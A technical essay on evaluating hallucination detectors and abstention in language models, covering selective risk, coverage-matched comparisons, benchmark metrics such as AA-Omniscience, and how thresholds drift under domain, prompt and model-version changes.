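A detector added to a model trained to abstain can only withhold more answers, because there is no answer to release when the model has said "I don't know". When Zhang and colleagues added a probe to TruthRL, the curve stopped at the share of questions that TruthRL answered on its own. At lower coverage, the combination was sometimes better than a probe on a model trained only for accuracy.

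### Better answers or better withholding

Training can lower the risk at a given coverage by improving the answers or by improving the choice of which to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate the two:

selective risk = e ÷ coverage − answering gain − (1 − coverage) ÷ coverage × withholding precision

e is the starting model's error rate. The answering gain is the net number of answers that training corrected (wrong answers made right minus right answers made wrong), divided by the number of answers released. Withholding precision is the share of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong.

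For detector A at 70% coverage, e is 0.2 and the answering gain is zero, because a detector doesn't change any answers. It flags 300 answers, of which 180 are wrong, so its withholding precision is 60%. The formula gives a risk of 0.286 − 0.257, or 2.9%, as before. If training corrected 14 of the 20 released errors and changed nothing else, the answering gain would be 14/700, or 2%, and the risk would fall to 0.9%, but the system would be no better at withholding wrong answers.

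Withholding precision can be used to compare two detectors only when they have equal coverage. In the running example, a perfect detector that flagged 300 answers would reach only 67%, because there are 200 errors to flag. For a trained model, the measure is also based on the starting model's answers. If the model learned a fact in training but still said "I don't know", this would count as a good decision to withhold.

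Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to three small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B) on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. They compared TruthRL with the starting model and three detectors. The averages over the nine combinations were:

| System | Withholding precision | Answering gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, average token log-probability | 59.5% | 0 |
| Starting model, P(True) | 74.8% | about 0 |
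| Starting model, semantic entropy | 84.6% | about 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1% |

TruthRL appeared much better at withholding answers when compared with token probabilities, but that advantage disappeared when it was compared with semantic entropy. Its remaining lead came from better answers. Comparing it only with token probabilities would have credited training with an improvement that a better confidence score can provide, although semantic entropy needed ten additional answers to each question.

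The researchers then trained the models only to answer accurately and added a detector afterwards, a method they call TAPS. The next table gives the average selective risk, with every system in a row at the same coverage. The TruthRL row averages over its three rewards.

| Abstention training | Its risk | Starting model, semantic entropy | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
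| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 27.4% | 31.2% | 27.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning teaches a model to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to its answer, and UCPO adjusts the incentive to abstain during training. Both did worse than semantic entropy on the starting model, which required no training. TruthRL was a stronger baseline. TAPS with a probe had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, but these are not 27 independent tests because the three rewards produced similar coverage. The average lead of TAPS, 1.5 percentage points, came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where it was 5.1 points ahead; on the other two models it was 0.3 points behind.

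Accuracy training lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons with the same kind of detector on the starting model. It also made some scores worse at ranking answers, especially for Llama. Probes held up better because the researchers trained new ones after the model changed. An operator who updates a model should also train a new probe and set a new threshold.

Two choices in the evaluation affect how far the figures apply. The researchers matched coverage on the test questions themselves by keeping the highest-scoring answers, up to the number the trained model had given. This matching uses no grades, so it doesn't depend on which answers are right, but an operator who set a threshold beforehand wouldn't get exactly the same coverage. The researchers also dropped any question for which one of the systems produced an unusable reply. Most of the unusable replies came from the starting models, so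 the comparison leaves out a practical benefit of training.

### A trained selector against a calibrated filter

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing which answers to release, using the same Qwen3-14B answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. The filter uses the model's own P(True), recalibrated on 500 graded answers. The selector is a version of the model trained on 8,000 graded answers to judge whether an answer is correct, then recalibrated on the same 500.

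Both released an answer if its estimated chance of being right was above 0.65 in one test and 0.85 in the other:

| Threshold | Filter's coverage | Filter's selective risk | Selector's coverage | Selector's selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | about 41% | 16.2% |
| 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| Both combined | 20.2% | 23.0% | 30.9% | 14.5% |

The first row is better evidence than the combined row, which is the paper's main result, because the selector and the filter happened to have almost equal coverage in the first row. The selector's error rate there was about 30% lower. Nearly all of the selector's gain in coverage came from the 0.85 threshold, where the filter released only two answers. The selector also ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with the filter's 0.78. The filter didn't improve when it was also fitted on the selector's 8,000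 training grades, so the selector gained from learning a new score rather than from having more grades to calibrate the old one.

Terven and colleagues compared the two systems' average scores under Chow's rule. At a threshold t, a right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong answer −t and an unanswered question 0. The selector averaged 0.0425 points per question and the filter 0.0242. To get an interval for the difference, the researchers resampled the questions with replacement 10,000 times, using the same draws for both systems. They also resampled the selector's three training runs, which had started from different random points. They used a 99% interval for each of five planned comparisons, which keeps the chance of any false result at about 5%. The selector's lead was 0.0183, with an interval of 0.0104 to 0.0259.

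The interval is probably too narrow because the 500 answers used for recalibration were not resampled. A different 500 would have given somewhat different probabilities, which would have changed which answers were released. This may not matter on TriviaQA, where the lead is large, but it could matter when two detectors perform more similarly.

The other three planned comparisons tested ways of training the model itself to abstain, and none gave a clear result. In one, the average benefit was 0.0358, almost twice the selector's lead, but two of the three training runs showed a gain and the third a loss, and the interval ran from −0.0224 to 0.0842. The benefit could have looked much more certain if the researchers had resampled only the questions and ignored the differences between runs.

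Grading may also have been a weakness, because the program accepted only answers that matched a listed one after minor clean-up. The researchers checked 150 responses, with ChatGPT proposing grades and one person reviewing each. Of the responses the program had marked wrong, 40 were right. The sample was chosen to include different kinds of cases, so it can't give an overall error rate for the grader. Correcting these grades reduced the selector's lead only from 0.0183 to 0.0180, but most responses kept their original grades.

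The selector did not carry over well to 500 questions from NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. It still beat the filter, with a selective risk of 43.0% compared with 63.6% at similar coverage, and an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.65. But it averaged −0.0120 points, while never answering would have scored zero. At a threshold of 0.65, at most about 35% of the released answers should have been wrong, but 45.7% were. The researchers had recalibrated the scores on TriviaQA and did not adjust them for NQ-Open. After the grading corrections, the average was −0.0040, with an interval that included zero.

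### Training a model for selective prediction

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* trains the model to rank its own answers instead of training a separate selector. The model writes an answer and states its confidence. The training program ranks a pool of 1,536 answers by confidence and gives each the weight it would have in AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. It adds that weight to the model's score if the answer is right and subtracts it if the answer is wrong. The weight is about 7.9 points for the most confident answer in the pool, about 0.7 for one in the middle and almost zero for the least confident.

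AURC itself penalises only errors. Rewarding right answers as well encourages higher confidence when the model is right. In the paper's tests, this widened the confidence gap between right and wrong answers.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They compared their method with training for accuracy alone and with training for both accuracy and calibration. The table gives the accuracy of the most confident answers at equal coverage, averaged over two versions of HotPotQA. The last two columns use agreement across eight answers instead of stated confidence.

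| Trained for | Stated confidence, 10% coverage | Stated confidence, 25% coverage | Agreement, 10% coverage | Agreement, 25% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 45.5% | 42.0% | 78.5% | 73.4% |
| Accuracy and calibration | 53.5% | 49.0% | 69.5% | 68.4% |
| Selective prediction | 66.0% | 63.2% | 82.0% | 73.4% |

Training for selective prediction helped a great deal when the score was the model's stated confidence. When the score was agreement across answers, this training was only slightly better than accuracy training at 10% coverage and no better at 25%. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a stronger score removed most of the advantage of special training. An accuracy-trained model with eight answers per question also beat the specially trained model with one. The special training is therefore most useful when an operator can generate only one answer per question.

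The average in the table also combines very different results. One version of HotPotQA, taken from earlier work, leaves out one or both of the key paragraphs for two thirds of its questions. On that version, the method's most confident 10% of answers were 76% correct, compared with 48% for calibration training. When all the necessary paragraphs were present, the figures were 56% and 59%. The method's advantage at this coverage came from questions where the model often lacked the evidence.

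The method's advantage over calibration training also depended on which model graded the answers. On four question sets unlike the training data, the method's AURC was 0.04 better with a small Llama model as the grader, but only 0.01 better with gpt-oss-20b.

The paper also compares the methods under an equal risk ceiling, on medical exam questions from MedQA. At least 75% of released answers had to be right. The researchers chose the loosest threshold that met this target on 1,272 validation questions and applied it to 1,273 new ones. No threshold met the target for the accuracy-trained model. The calibration-trained model reached 81.0% on the validation questions but only 72.2% on the new ones, at 1.4% coverage. The model trained for selective prediction reached 78.9% on both, at 3.0% coverage.

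Those percentages correspond to about 13 right answers out of 18 for the calibration-trained model and 30 out of 38 for the other. With eight errors in 38 answers, the 95% upper bound on selective risk is about 35%, so the test can't establish that the system meets its 25% ceiling. The operator couldn't make the system more cautious either, because the threshold was already at 1.0, the highest confidence the model can output.

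## Why comparisons at a fixed threshold can mislead

Many published comparisons apply the same threshold to every detector's scores, or report one rate per system at whatever coverage each happens to have, instead of setting a separate threshold for each detector. The worse detector can then come out ahead even when every figure is correct. Readers can often spot the problem from the published numbers.

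### The same cut-off on different scales

What a cut-off of 0.5 means depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose detector A catches 80% of wrong answers and keeps 90% of right ones at a cut-off of 0.5, and catches 98% and keeps 65% at 0.71. If its developer squares every score, a cut-off of 0.5 now flags every answer that used to score below about 0.71. A's catch rate at 0.5 is then 98% and its keep rate is 65%, although its trade-off curve hasn't changed.

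*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) applies a threshold of 0.5 to five detectors that judge whether a text is faithful to a source document. The paper's own detector, HallDetect, splits the text into claims and has a small model estimate how strongly passages in the source support or contradict each one. NLI Only applies the same model to the whole text. A third detector measures how far the text is in meaning from the source, a fourth measures how far it is from five newly written versions, and the last asks a language model for a yes or no. The 0.5 threshold is therefore a probability for one detector and a distance for another.

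HallDetect's risk scale also has a jump. A claim's score is its best support minus its strongest contradiction, and the text's risk score is one minus the geometric mean of the claim scores. Two claims at 0.9 and 0.4 give a risk of 0.4, and the text passes. If any claim scores zero or less, the risk is 1.

On a set of news summaries called QAGS-CNN/DM, HallDetect caught 97% of the unfaithful summaries when a Mistral model extracted the claims. Its precision, the share of flagged summaries that were unfaithful, was 63%. NLI Only caught 52% with a precision of 83%. HallDetect may rank the summaries better, or 0.5 may be a stricter cut-off on its scale than on NLI Only's.

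A reader can check for this by comparing how many answers each detector flags, which equals the number of wrong answers times the catch rate, divided by the precision. If both detectors judged the same summaries, HallDetect flagged about two and a half times as many as the other detector. A gap that wide is a good reason to compare them again at equal coverage or an equal catch rate.

### Rates quoted without coverage

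A system can improve some error rates just by answering less. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, shows how, because it reports several measures that respond differently to a declined question. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without search or other tools, under an instruction to answer only if confident. A grading model then marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of each,

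index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The index gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, so L, the number of right answers that one error cancels out, is 1. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined. Withholding a right answer increases the denominator, which lowers the rate.

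In the running example, at a catch rate of 90%, detector A releases 680 right answers and 20 wrong ones, for a hallucination rate of 20/320, or 6.3%. Detector B releases 580 right answers and 20 wrong ones, for a rate of 20/420, or 4.8%. B's rate is better because it withholds 100 more right answers. A scores higher on the index, with 66 points to B's 56.

In a similar case from the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5. But Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5 answered 39% correctly. If we leave out partly correct replies, these figures imply about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions for Haiku and 49 for GPT-5. An answer from either model was therefore about equally likely to be wrong, since about 58% of Haiku's answers and 56% of GPT-5's were wrong.

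A very small model, MiniCPM5-1B from the Chinese laboratory OpenBMB, later took first place on the hallucination rate, with 1% on the results page for the original questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. It has about one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. GPT-6 Astra leads the index with 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 leads on accuracy with 67%.

MiniCPM5-1B reached its 1% rate by declining the vast majority of questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026). Its index was −1, so it gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones. From these two figures, allowing for rounding, we can infer that it answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly, and that wrong answers made up at least 60% of its right and wrong answers combined. Declining was still a good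 policy for such a small model, since others under two billion parameters scored between −70 and −89 on the index.

A user on the model's download page asked whether the result was a mistake. OpenBMB replied that a small model can get a good rate by refusing to answer often, and that people should read the rate together with the answer rate and accuracy.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to a new version with 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones, so Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores across versions. The index is now called the net score. On the current results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a different model leads on each measure. The counts per 100 questions below follow from the published scores and rates:

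| Model | Leads on | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | net score (54) | about 59 | about 5 | about 36 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | accuracy (68%) | 68 | about 22 | about 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | hallucination rate (4%) | at most 49 | about 2 to 4 | at least 49 |

Fable 5.1's net score of 46 corresponds to a hallucination rate of about 69%. It is still a better choice than Carbon for someone who thinks a wrong answer cancels out less than about half of a right one, but Carbon is better for anyone who penalizes errors more heavily. Argon's hallucination rate of 4% doesn't show whether it is better than either model, because Argon could have that rate whether it answered 49% of the questions correctly or far fewer.

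One measure can also improve while another worsens when a company updates a model. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the AA-Omniscience index, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain, and its score rose because its right answers increased by more than its wrong ones.

People often quote the hallucination rate alone. The 2026 blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev) says GPT-5.5 "hallucinates 3x more" than GLM-5.2, based on rates of 86% and 28%. But GPT-5.5 gave three times as many wrong answers only if both models got the same number of questions right.

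Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, scores accuracy and the hallucination rate separately. Accuracy counts for 10% of the total and one minus the hallucination rate for 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*). A model that declined every question would get the full 5 points for not hallucinating. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would also get 5 points, all for accuracy.

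Precision has the same weakness in systems that delete doubtful items. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) studied AI code review, in which models report possible defects and a filter drops some of the reports. If the filter mostly drops false reports, precision rises, but precision doesn't show how many real defects were also dropped. In a single observation, when Kwon required models from different companies to agree, the error rate fell and the number of accepted findings dropped from eight to six. Kwon also describes a production tool whose filter keeps no list, count or log of the comments it deletes, so nobody can find out afterwards what was lost.

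A reader can check the comparison by finding out how many answers the system withheld and how many of those were right. If nobody has graded the withheld answers, grading a random sample of them will give an estimate.

### Curves that cross

A researcher who tests A and B only at the catch-all threshold will choose B, although A does better at the other seven operating points.

A shrinking gap between two detectors can be a sign that their curves will cross. As the catch rate rises from 90% to 99.5%, A's lead in right answers kept falls from 100 to 80, 60, 40 and then 20. That trend is a reason to check higher catch rates before using A at a very strict threshold. Once both detectors have scored the same graded answers, it takes little work to subtract one keep rate from the other at several catch rates.

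Comparing two detectors at a single threshold may not show which is better. For every 100 unfaithful news summaries in Oukelmoun and colleagues' test, HallDetect caught about 45 more than NLI Only at a threshold of 0.5, but raised about 47 more false alarms. At that threshold, HallDetect was therefore better only for someone who considers a missed error at least slightly worse than a false alarm. The paper doesn't report whether NLI Only, with a stricter threshold, would catch 97% of unfaithful summaries with fewer or more false alarms than HallDetect.

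### When one label decides the winner

B's lead at the catch-all threshold depends on A's most confident wrong answer, which is 121st in A's ranking. Suppose someone looks at that answer again and finds that the grader made a mistake and it was right. The test then has 801 right answers and 199 wrong ones:

| | A keeps | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Original grades | 120 | 400 |
| Corrected, if another wrong answer sets B's threshold | 441 | 400 |
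| Corrected, if the same answer also set B's threshold | 441 | 421 |

With both detectors' scores unchanged, correcting one label turns a lead of 280 for B into a lead of 41 for A, or 20 if the relabeled answer had determined both thresholds.

Even a careful grader can make such a mistake. If a grader wrongly rejects 1% of right answers at random, it has a 70% chance of rejecting at least one of A's 120 highest-scoring right answers and a 98% chance of rejecting at least one of B's top 400. Any such rejection would raise the catch-all threshold, so a comparison at this threshold would mostly measure where the grading mistakes fell in each ranking.

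Any manual check of the highest-scoring wrong answers should cover both detectors. Checking only the losing detector's errors would bias the result, because corrections could only help that detector. The person checking shouldn't know which detector gave an answer its high score. Reporting how many right answers each detector keeps when it is allowed to miss one or two wrong ones also shows whether the result depends on a single label. With the original grades, allowing one miss raises one detector's keep rate from 15% to 55% and the other's from 50% to 52.5%.

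### How many of the test answers are wrong

Suppose detector A always catches 90% of wrong answers and keeps 85% of right ones. Several common measures still change with the share of wrong answers in the test. One is F1, which combines precision and catch rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate ÷ (precision + catch rate)

| Share of answers that are wrong | A's selective risk | A's precision | A's F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
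|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 24% | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 2.9% | 60% | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 10.5% | 86% | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 26.1% | 95% | 0.92 | 0.86 |

As wrong answers become more common, selective risk gets worse while precision and F1 get better. If two papers report F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.72 on different tests, their detectors may still separate right answers from wrong ones equally well. The last column gives the score of a detector that flags every answer. When three quarters of the answers are wrong, its score is within 0.07 of A's.

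HallDetect's F1 was between 0.73 and 0.77 on the news summaries, depending on which model extracted the claims, but only 0.33 to 0.36 on TofuEval, a set of dialogue summaries. The drop came from precision, which fell to between 21% and 22%. HallDetect still caught between 82% and 95% of the unfaithful dialogue summaries.

The published rates imply that at most 23% of the dialogue summaries were unfaithful, because HallDetect with Mistral flagged about 3.3 faithful summaries for every unfaithful one in the set. If 23% were unfaithful, flagging every summary would give an F1 of 0.38, slightly above HallDetect's 0.36.

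A lower error rate could explain much of the drop. If half of the news summaries were unfaithful, HallDetect's figures there would imply a keep rate of about 42%. If its catch and keep rates stayed the same but only 20% of the summaries were unfaithful, its F1 would fall from 0.76 to 0.45. The rest of the drop would have to come from dialogue being harder to judge. Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that F1 at a fixed cut-off of 0.5 makes their method look better where errors are common, and they leave curves and AUROC to future work.

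How researchers build a test can also determine its share of wrong answers. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) look for a pattern in a model's activations that separates right answers from wrong ones. For each of 50 questions, they subtract the average activations for the wrong answers from those for the right answer, then average the differences to get a direction. A new answer's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

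One test of this error detector used 500 multiple-choice science questions and treated every option as a separate answer. That gave 500 right answers and 1,499 wrong ones, so a program that flagged every answer as wrong would have a precision of 75%. The question writers supplied the wrong options, so their share doesn't depend on how often the model would choose one.

Armstrong and colleagues mainly used AUROC, which doesn't depend on that share. Their detector reached 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the model's own probabilities. They say that the scores of right and wrong answers overlap heavily and that the method isn't reliable on its own.

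If the scores are bell-shaped, we can estimate an operating point from their averages and spreads. When set to catch 90% of wrong answers, the detector would keep about 28% of right ones. Its precision would be 79% on the paper's test, but 24% on a set where 20% of the answers were wrong. Its F1 on the paper's test would be 0.84, lower than the 0.86 from flagging every answer.

Readers can check whether different error rates explain a gap in scores by finding the share of wrong answers in each test and calculating the score for flagging every answer. Catch rate, keep rate and AUROC are safer for comparing tests, though they can also change if one test's errors are harder to detect.

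### Thresholds tuned on the test answers

Suppose two teams evaluate the same detector on a test that contains 50 wrong answers. The first team uses the test grades to set the threshold just above the highest-scoring wrong answer, and reports a catch rate of 100%. The second team sets its threshold the same way on a calibration set, which also has 50 wrong answers, and applies it unchanged to the test. Because both sets contain the same number of wrong answers, the second team has a 50% chance of reporting at least one miss, even though it uses the same detector and a sounder method.

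Choosing anything else by its test results has a similar effect. A team might try several prompts, layers of the model's internal activations, or ways of combining token probabilities, and report the best. When Armstrong and colleagues compared layers for choosing among answers, they used 20% of the questions to pick a layer and reported results on the other 80%.

A reader can check which answers the researchers used to set the threshold and whether they fixed the rule before seeing the results. Kwon fixed the scoring method in advance and tested it on claims with known answers. The method rejected all 12 fabricated claims and kept 11 of the 12 real ones. Two of the four predictions Kwon wrote down beforehand were wrong. In an earlier scoring method, which failed badly, human graders counted claims in four runs where the system had given no answer.

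Private test questions offer another check. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its AA-Omniscience questions and keeps others secret. When it launched the new version, the scores of 86 models on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points. If developers start to tune their models on the public questions, scores on the public set should become higher than scores on the secret set.

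### When the system releases almost nothing

In Terven and colleagues' strictest test, the filter's selective risk of 0% came from only two released answers, so a single error would have raised it to 50%. With no errors among two answers, the 95% upper bound on the true risk is 78%. The bound falls to 26% with no errors among 10 answers and to 5.8% with none among 50.

Each percentage should therefore come with the number of answers released and the number of those that were wrong. Even these counts can make the evidence look stronger than it is if some of the answers are repeats.

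Kwon's study compared ways of reviewing code that contained a planted defect. A system that reviewed the code twice found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, while one that reviewed it once found it in 14 of 24. A standard test that treats the runs as independent gives a 1.7% chance of a difference at least this large if both systems were equally good. But each system's 24 runs were three repeats on each of eight pieces of code, and repeats on the same code usually gave the same result, so the runs were not independent.

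When the results are counted by case, the double review did better on five, worse on none and the same on three. If the two systems were equally good, the chance of all five differences going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so Kwon no longer counts the result as significant. Kwon also found no errors in 178 graded claims, which would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 2% if the claims were independent. Many of them came from the same code, so Kwon does not report that limit.

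### The case for testing at one point

A deployed system runs at one threshold, and an average over all thresholds can hide a failure at that one. A hypothetical detector C gives 176 of the 200 wrong answers lower scores than every right answer, and gives the other 24 higher scores than every right answer. Its AUROC is 0.88, the same as B's. C can catch 88% of wrong answers without losing any right ones, which B can't do. But an operator who has to catch 90% would lose every right answer with C and keep 72.5% of them with B. Area metrics also have other faults, such as the heavy weight that AURC gives to a few confident errors.

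There are also practical reasons to compare systems at a fixed threshold. Oukelmoun and colleagues describe their results at 0.5 as what the detector can do without tuning for each data set, which is useful to someone who has no graded answers and won't change the threshold. They also argue that missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm in an audit, which would justify a strict threshold. Comparing models at a single operating point also makes sense when the model itself determines whether to answer, as in AA-Omniscience, and the user can't adjust how readily it declines.

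These arguments support testing a detector at the setting the system will use. They don't justify choosing 0.5 for every detector just because it is halfway up the scale, or ranking detectors for people who will use different thresholds. An operator with a target should choose a detector by its result at that target, and check the curve to see what happens if the target changes. A developer who doesn't know the users' targets should report the curve first.

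### What a report should contain

A report that compares detectors should give:

1. **Counts.** At each threshold, how many right and wrong answers the system released and how many of each it flagged. Partly correct answers and safety refusals need separate counts.
2. **The share of wrong answers in the test.** The report should explain whether they are the model's own mistakes or come from the way the researchers built the test, and what flagging everything would score.
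3. **The threshold rule.** This includes the target, the answers used to set each detector's threshold, and whether the researchers fixed the rule before seeing the test results.
4. **Results on both sides of the target.** A full curve is best. Otherwise, for a target of 90%, keep rates at catch rates of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% would reveal most crossings.
5. **A manual check of the most confident errors.** It should cover every detector, with results before and after any corrections.
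6. **Intervals.** The difference between two detectors needs one as well as each rate. If several answers share a document or a case, the researchers should resample whole documents or cases.
7. **A file with each answer's grade and every detector's score for it.** Readers can use it to test a threshold that suits their own costs, and to redo the comparison if someone later finds a wrong label.

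## Keeping a threshold valid in use

Every guarantee in the earlier sections assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration set, and that the same model, prompt and detector produce the answers and scores. These assumptions may hold when an operator sets the threshold, but users later ask about new subjects, someone rewrites the prompt, or the provider updates the model. The catch rate, keep rate and selective risk at the same threshold may then change.

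### Which rate moves first

An operator can detect some changes by tracking coverage, which doesn't require grading any answers. When the share of wrong answers doubled in the earlier example, detector A's coverage fell from 70% to 55%.

A new topic can do as much harm without changing coverage. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 questions are now on a topic that the model gets wrong half the time. If A doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones on that topic and releases 70% of each, coverage stays at 70%, but A's catch rate falls from 90% to 77% and selective risk rises from 2.9% to 7.6%.

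| Change | What moves first | Visible without grading? |
|---|---|---|
| More hard questions of familiar kinds | coverage falls and selective risk rises | yes, in coverage |
| A new topic with confident mistakes | catch rate falls | often not |
| A new version that scores every answer higher | catch rate falls, keep rate and coverage rise | yes, in coverage |
| A new prompt | selective risk, if the same score now means a different chance of being right | only if coverage or scores also change |

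### A change of subject

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) tested a model trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, on an equal mix of SQuAD and one of five other question sets. The confidence score was the probability the model gave its chosen answer. At a score of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on questions from the other sets. To keep 80% of its answers right on the mix, the model could answer only 48% of the questions. If the scores had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it could have answered 75%.

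The remedy was a separate classifier that predicted whether the model was right, using the lengths of the passage and answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Trained on SQuAD alone, it raised coverage to 54%. Adding training examples from an unfamiliar set other than the one in the test raised coverage to 56%. The classifier hardly helped when all the test questions came from one source, familiar or not, because the difficulty lay in using one threshold for both familiar and unfamiliar questions.

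Kamath and colleagues read these figures off the test curves. Later studies set thresholds beforehand and then changed the questions. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used small language models that choose from a list of options. It tested candidate thresholds in a fixed order to find ones that would keep the error rate at or below 10%, with 90% confidence. On changed data, the error rate exceeded 10% in 5 to 15 of 27 tests when the score was the model's highest probability, and in 3 to 5 when it was a learned score that combined several signals. A valid guarantee would allow about three such tests, but Saeed and colleagues say that no guarantee is possible for changes nobody has seen.

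The score also leaves out how far a question is from the familiar data. That distance correlated with errors on some new data sets but not on others.

Withholding answers helps less as the text becomes less familiar. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested models that pick out names in financial text. On familiar text, releasing only the highest-scoring 40% of sentences cut the share with an error from 34% to below 2%. On somewhat different text, withholding low-scoring sentences cut the share from 59% to between 15% and 25%. On very different text, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no score could be used to pick out a usefully large set of good ones.

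Thresholds sometimes carry over to new data. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on LongFact and applied them to FactScore, both of which test the facts in long answers. Averaged over several models, the risk stayed broadly near its target. But Terven and colleagues' selector failed when moved from TriviaQA to NQ-Open, although both are sets of short factual questions. Because a threshold can fail even on similar questions, an operator has to grade some of the new answers to check whether it still works.

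### A frozen threshold on new scans

*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) tested a medical system in this way. Five neural networks each estimate the chance that a lump in the thyroid is cancer. If they disagree too much, or their average estimate is neither high nor low, a radiologist reviews the ultrasound image. Otherwise the system suggests a biopsy or no biopsy.

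The researchers developed it on 5,000 images from a collection called TN5000, with separate images for training, calibration, setting thresholds and testing. They wanted at least 95% of biopsy recommendations to be for cancers. They then applied a system trained and calibrated on TN5000, with its thresholds unchanged, to 614 images from another collection, TN3K. The table compares the two at the setting designed to let 80% of images past the disagreement check:

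| | TN5000 | TN3K |
|---|---|---|
| Images sent to a radiologist | 31% | 63% |
| Cancers recommended for biopsy | 80% | 58% |
| Benign lumps recommended for biopsy | 10% | 22% |
| Biopsy recommendations that were for cancers | 95% | 62% |

Cancers made up 71% of TN5000 but only 38% of TN3K. If the rates for cancers and benign lumps had stayed the same, that difference alone would have lowered the last figure from 95% to about 83%. The rest of the drop occurred because the system separated cancers from benign lumps less well (AUROC 0.79 instead of 0.94). The researchers had cropped the two collections differently, so some of the loss may come from image preparation rather than from the patients or scanners.

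Withholding more answers didn't solve the problem. In the main test on TN3K, a stricter disagreement limit sent 84% of images to a radiologist, but still only 77% of the biopsy recommendations were for cancers. None of the five settings tested did noticeably better. The system never suggested "no biopsy" for a cancer, but it made that suggestion only six times, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate for that suggestion is 39%. Sadib and colleagues conclude that each site needs its own recalibration.

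### New prompts and new versions

Changing the prompt can invalidate a threshold even if the questions stay the same. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge that was meant to keep selective risk at or below 10%. The risk was 7.3% with the original prompt and 7.8% with a more formal one, but 20.3% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

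With the reasoning prompt, the system made more errors even though coverage fell from 87% to 67%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning prompt spreading the model's probability over more options. That spreading alone would only make the system withhold more answers, so answers with the same score must also have become less likely to be right. Recalibrating on answers to the new prompt lowered the risk to 6.7% but also cut coverage to 36%.

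Many detectors are language models that score answers, and they get updated too. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. From Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, scores rose by about a third of their standard deviation. A new threshold can largely correct a shift like that. If an update changes how the answers rank, no threshold can restore the old choices, and the operator has to score past answers again. From Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the new version gave 93% of proposals the same score, so no threshold could separate them. When this happens, Zhang and Yang advise against using the new version. The same update didn't cause this problem on code reviews, so operators have to test an update on the kind of material their own detector scores. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 test calls are enough to tell which problem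 an update has caused.

*RADE* (2026) suggests running the old and new systems on a fixed set of requests and measuring the share whose outcome changes, for example from released to flagged. This can reveal changes that coverage doesn't show. If 100 of 1,000 requests change from released to flagged and another 100 change from flagged to released, coverage stays the same even though 20% of outcomes have changed. The measure misses cases where both systems release an answer but it changes from right to wrong, so someone also has to grade the answers.

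### One threshold for different groups

Selective risk can be low overall but high for some users or subjects. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 questions in the running example are about tax law. At a 90% catch rate, detector A might release 60 of the tax law answers, 12 of them wrong. Selective risk would then be 20% on tax law, 1.3% on everything else and 2.9% overall.

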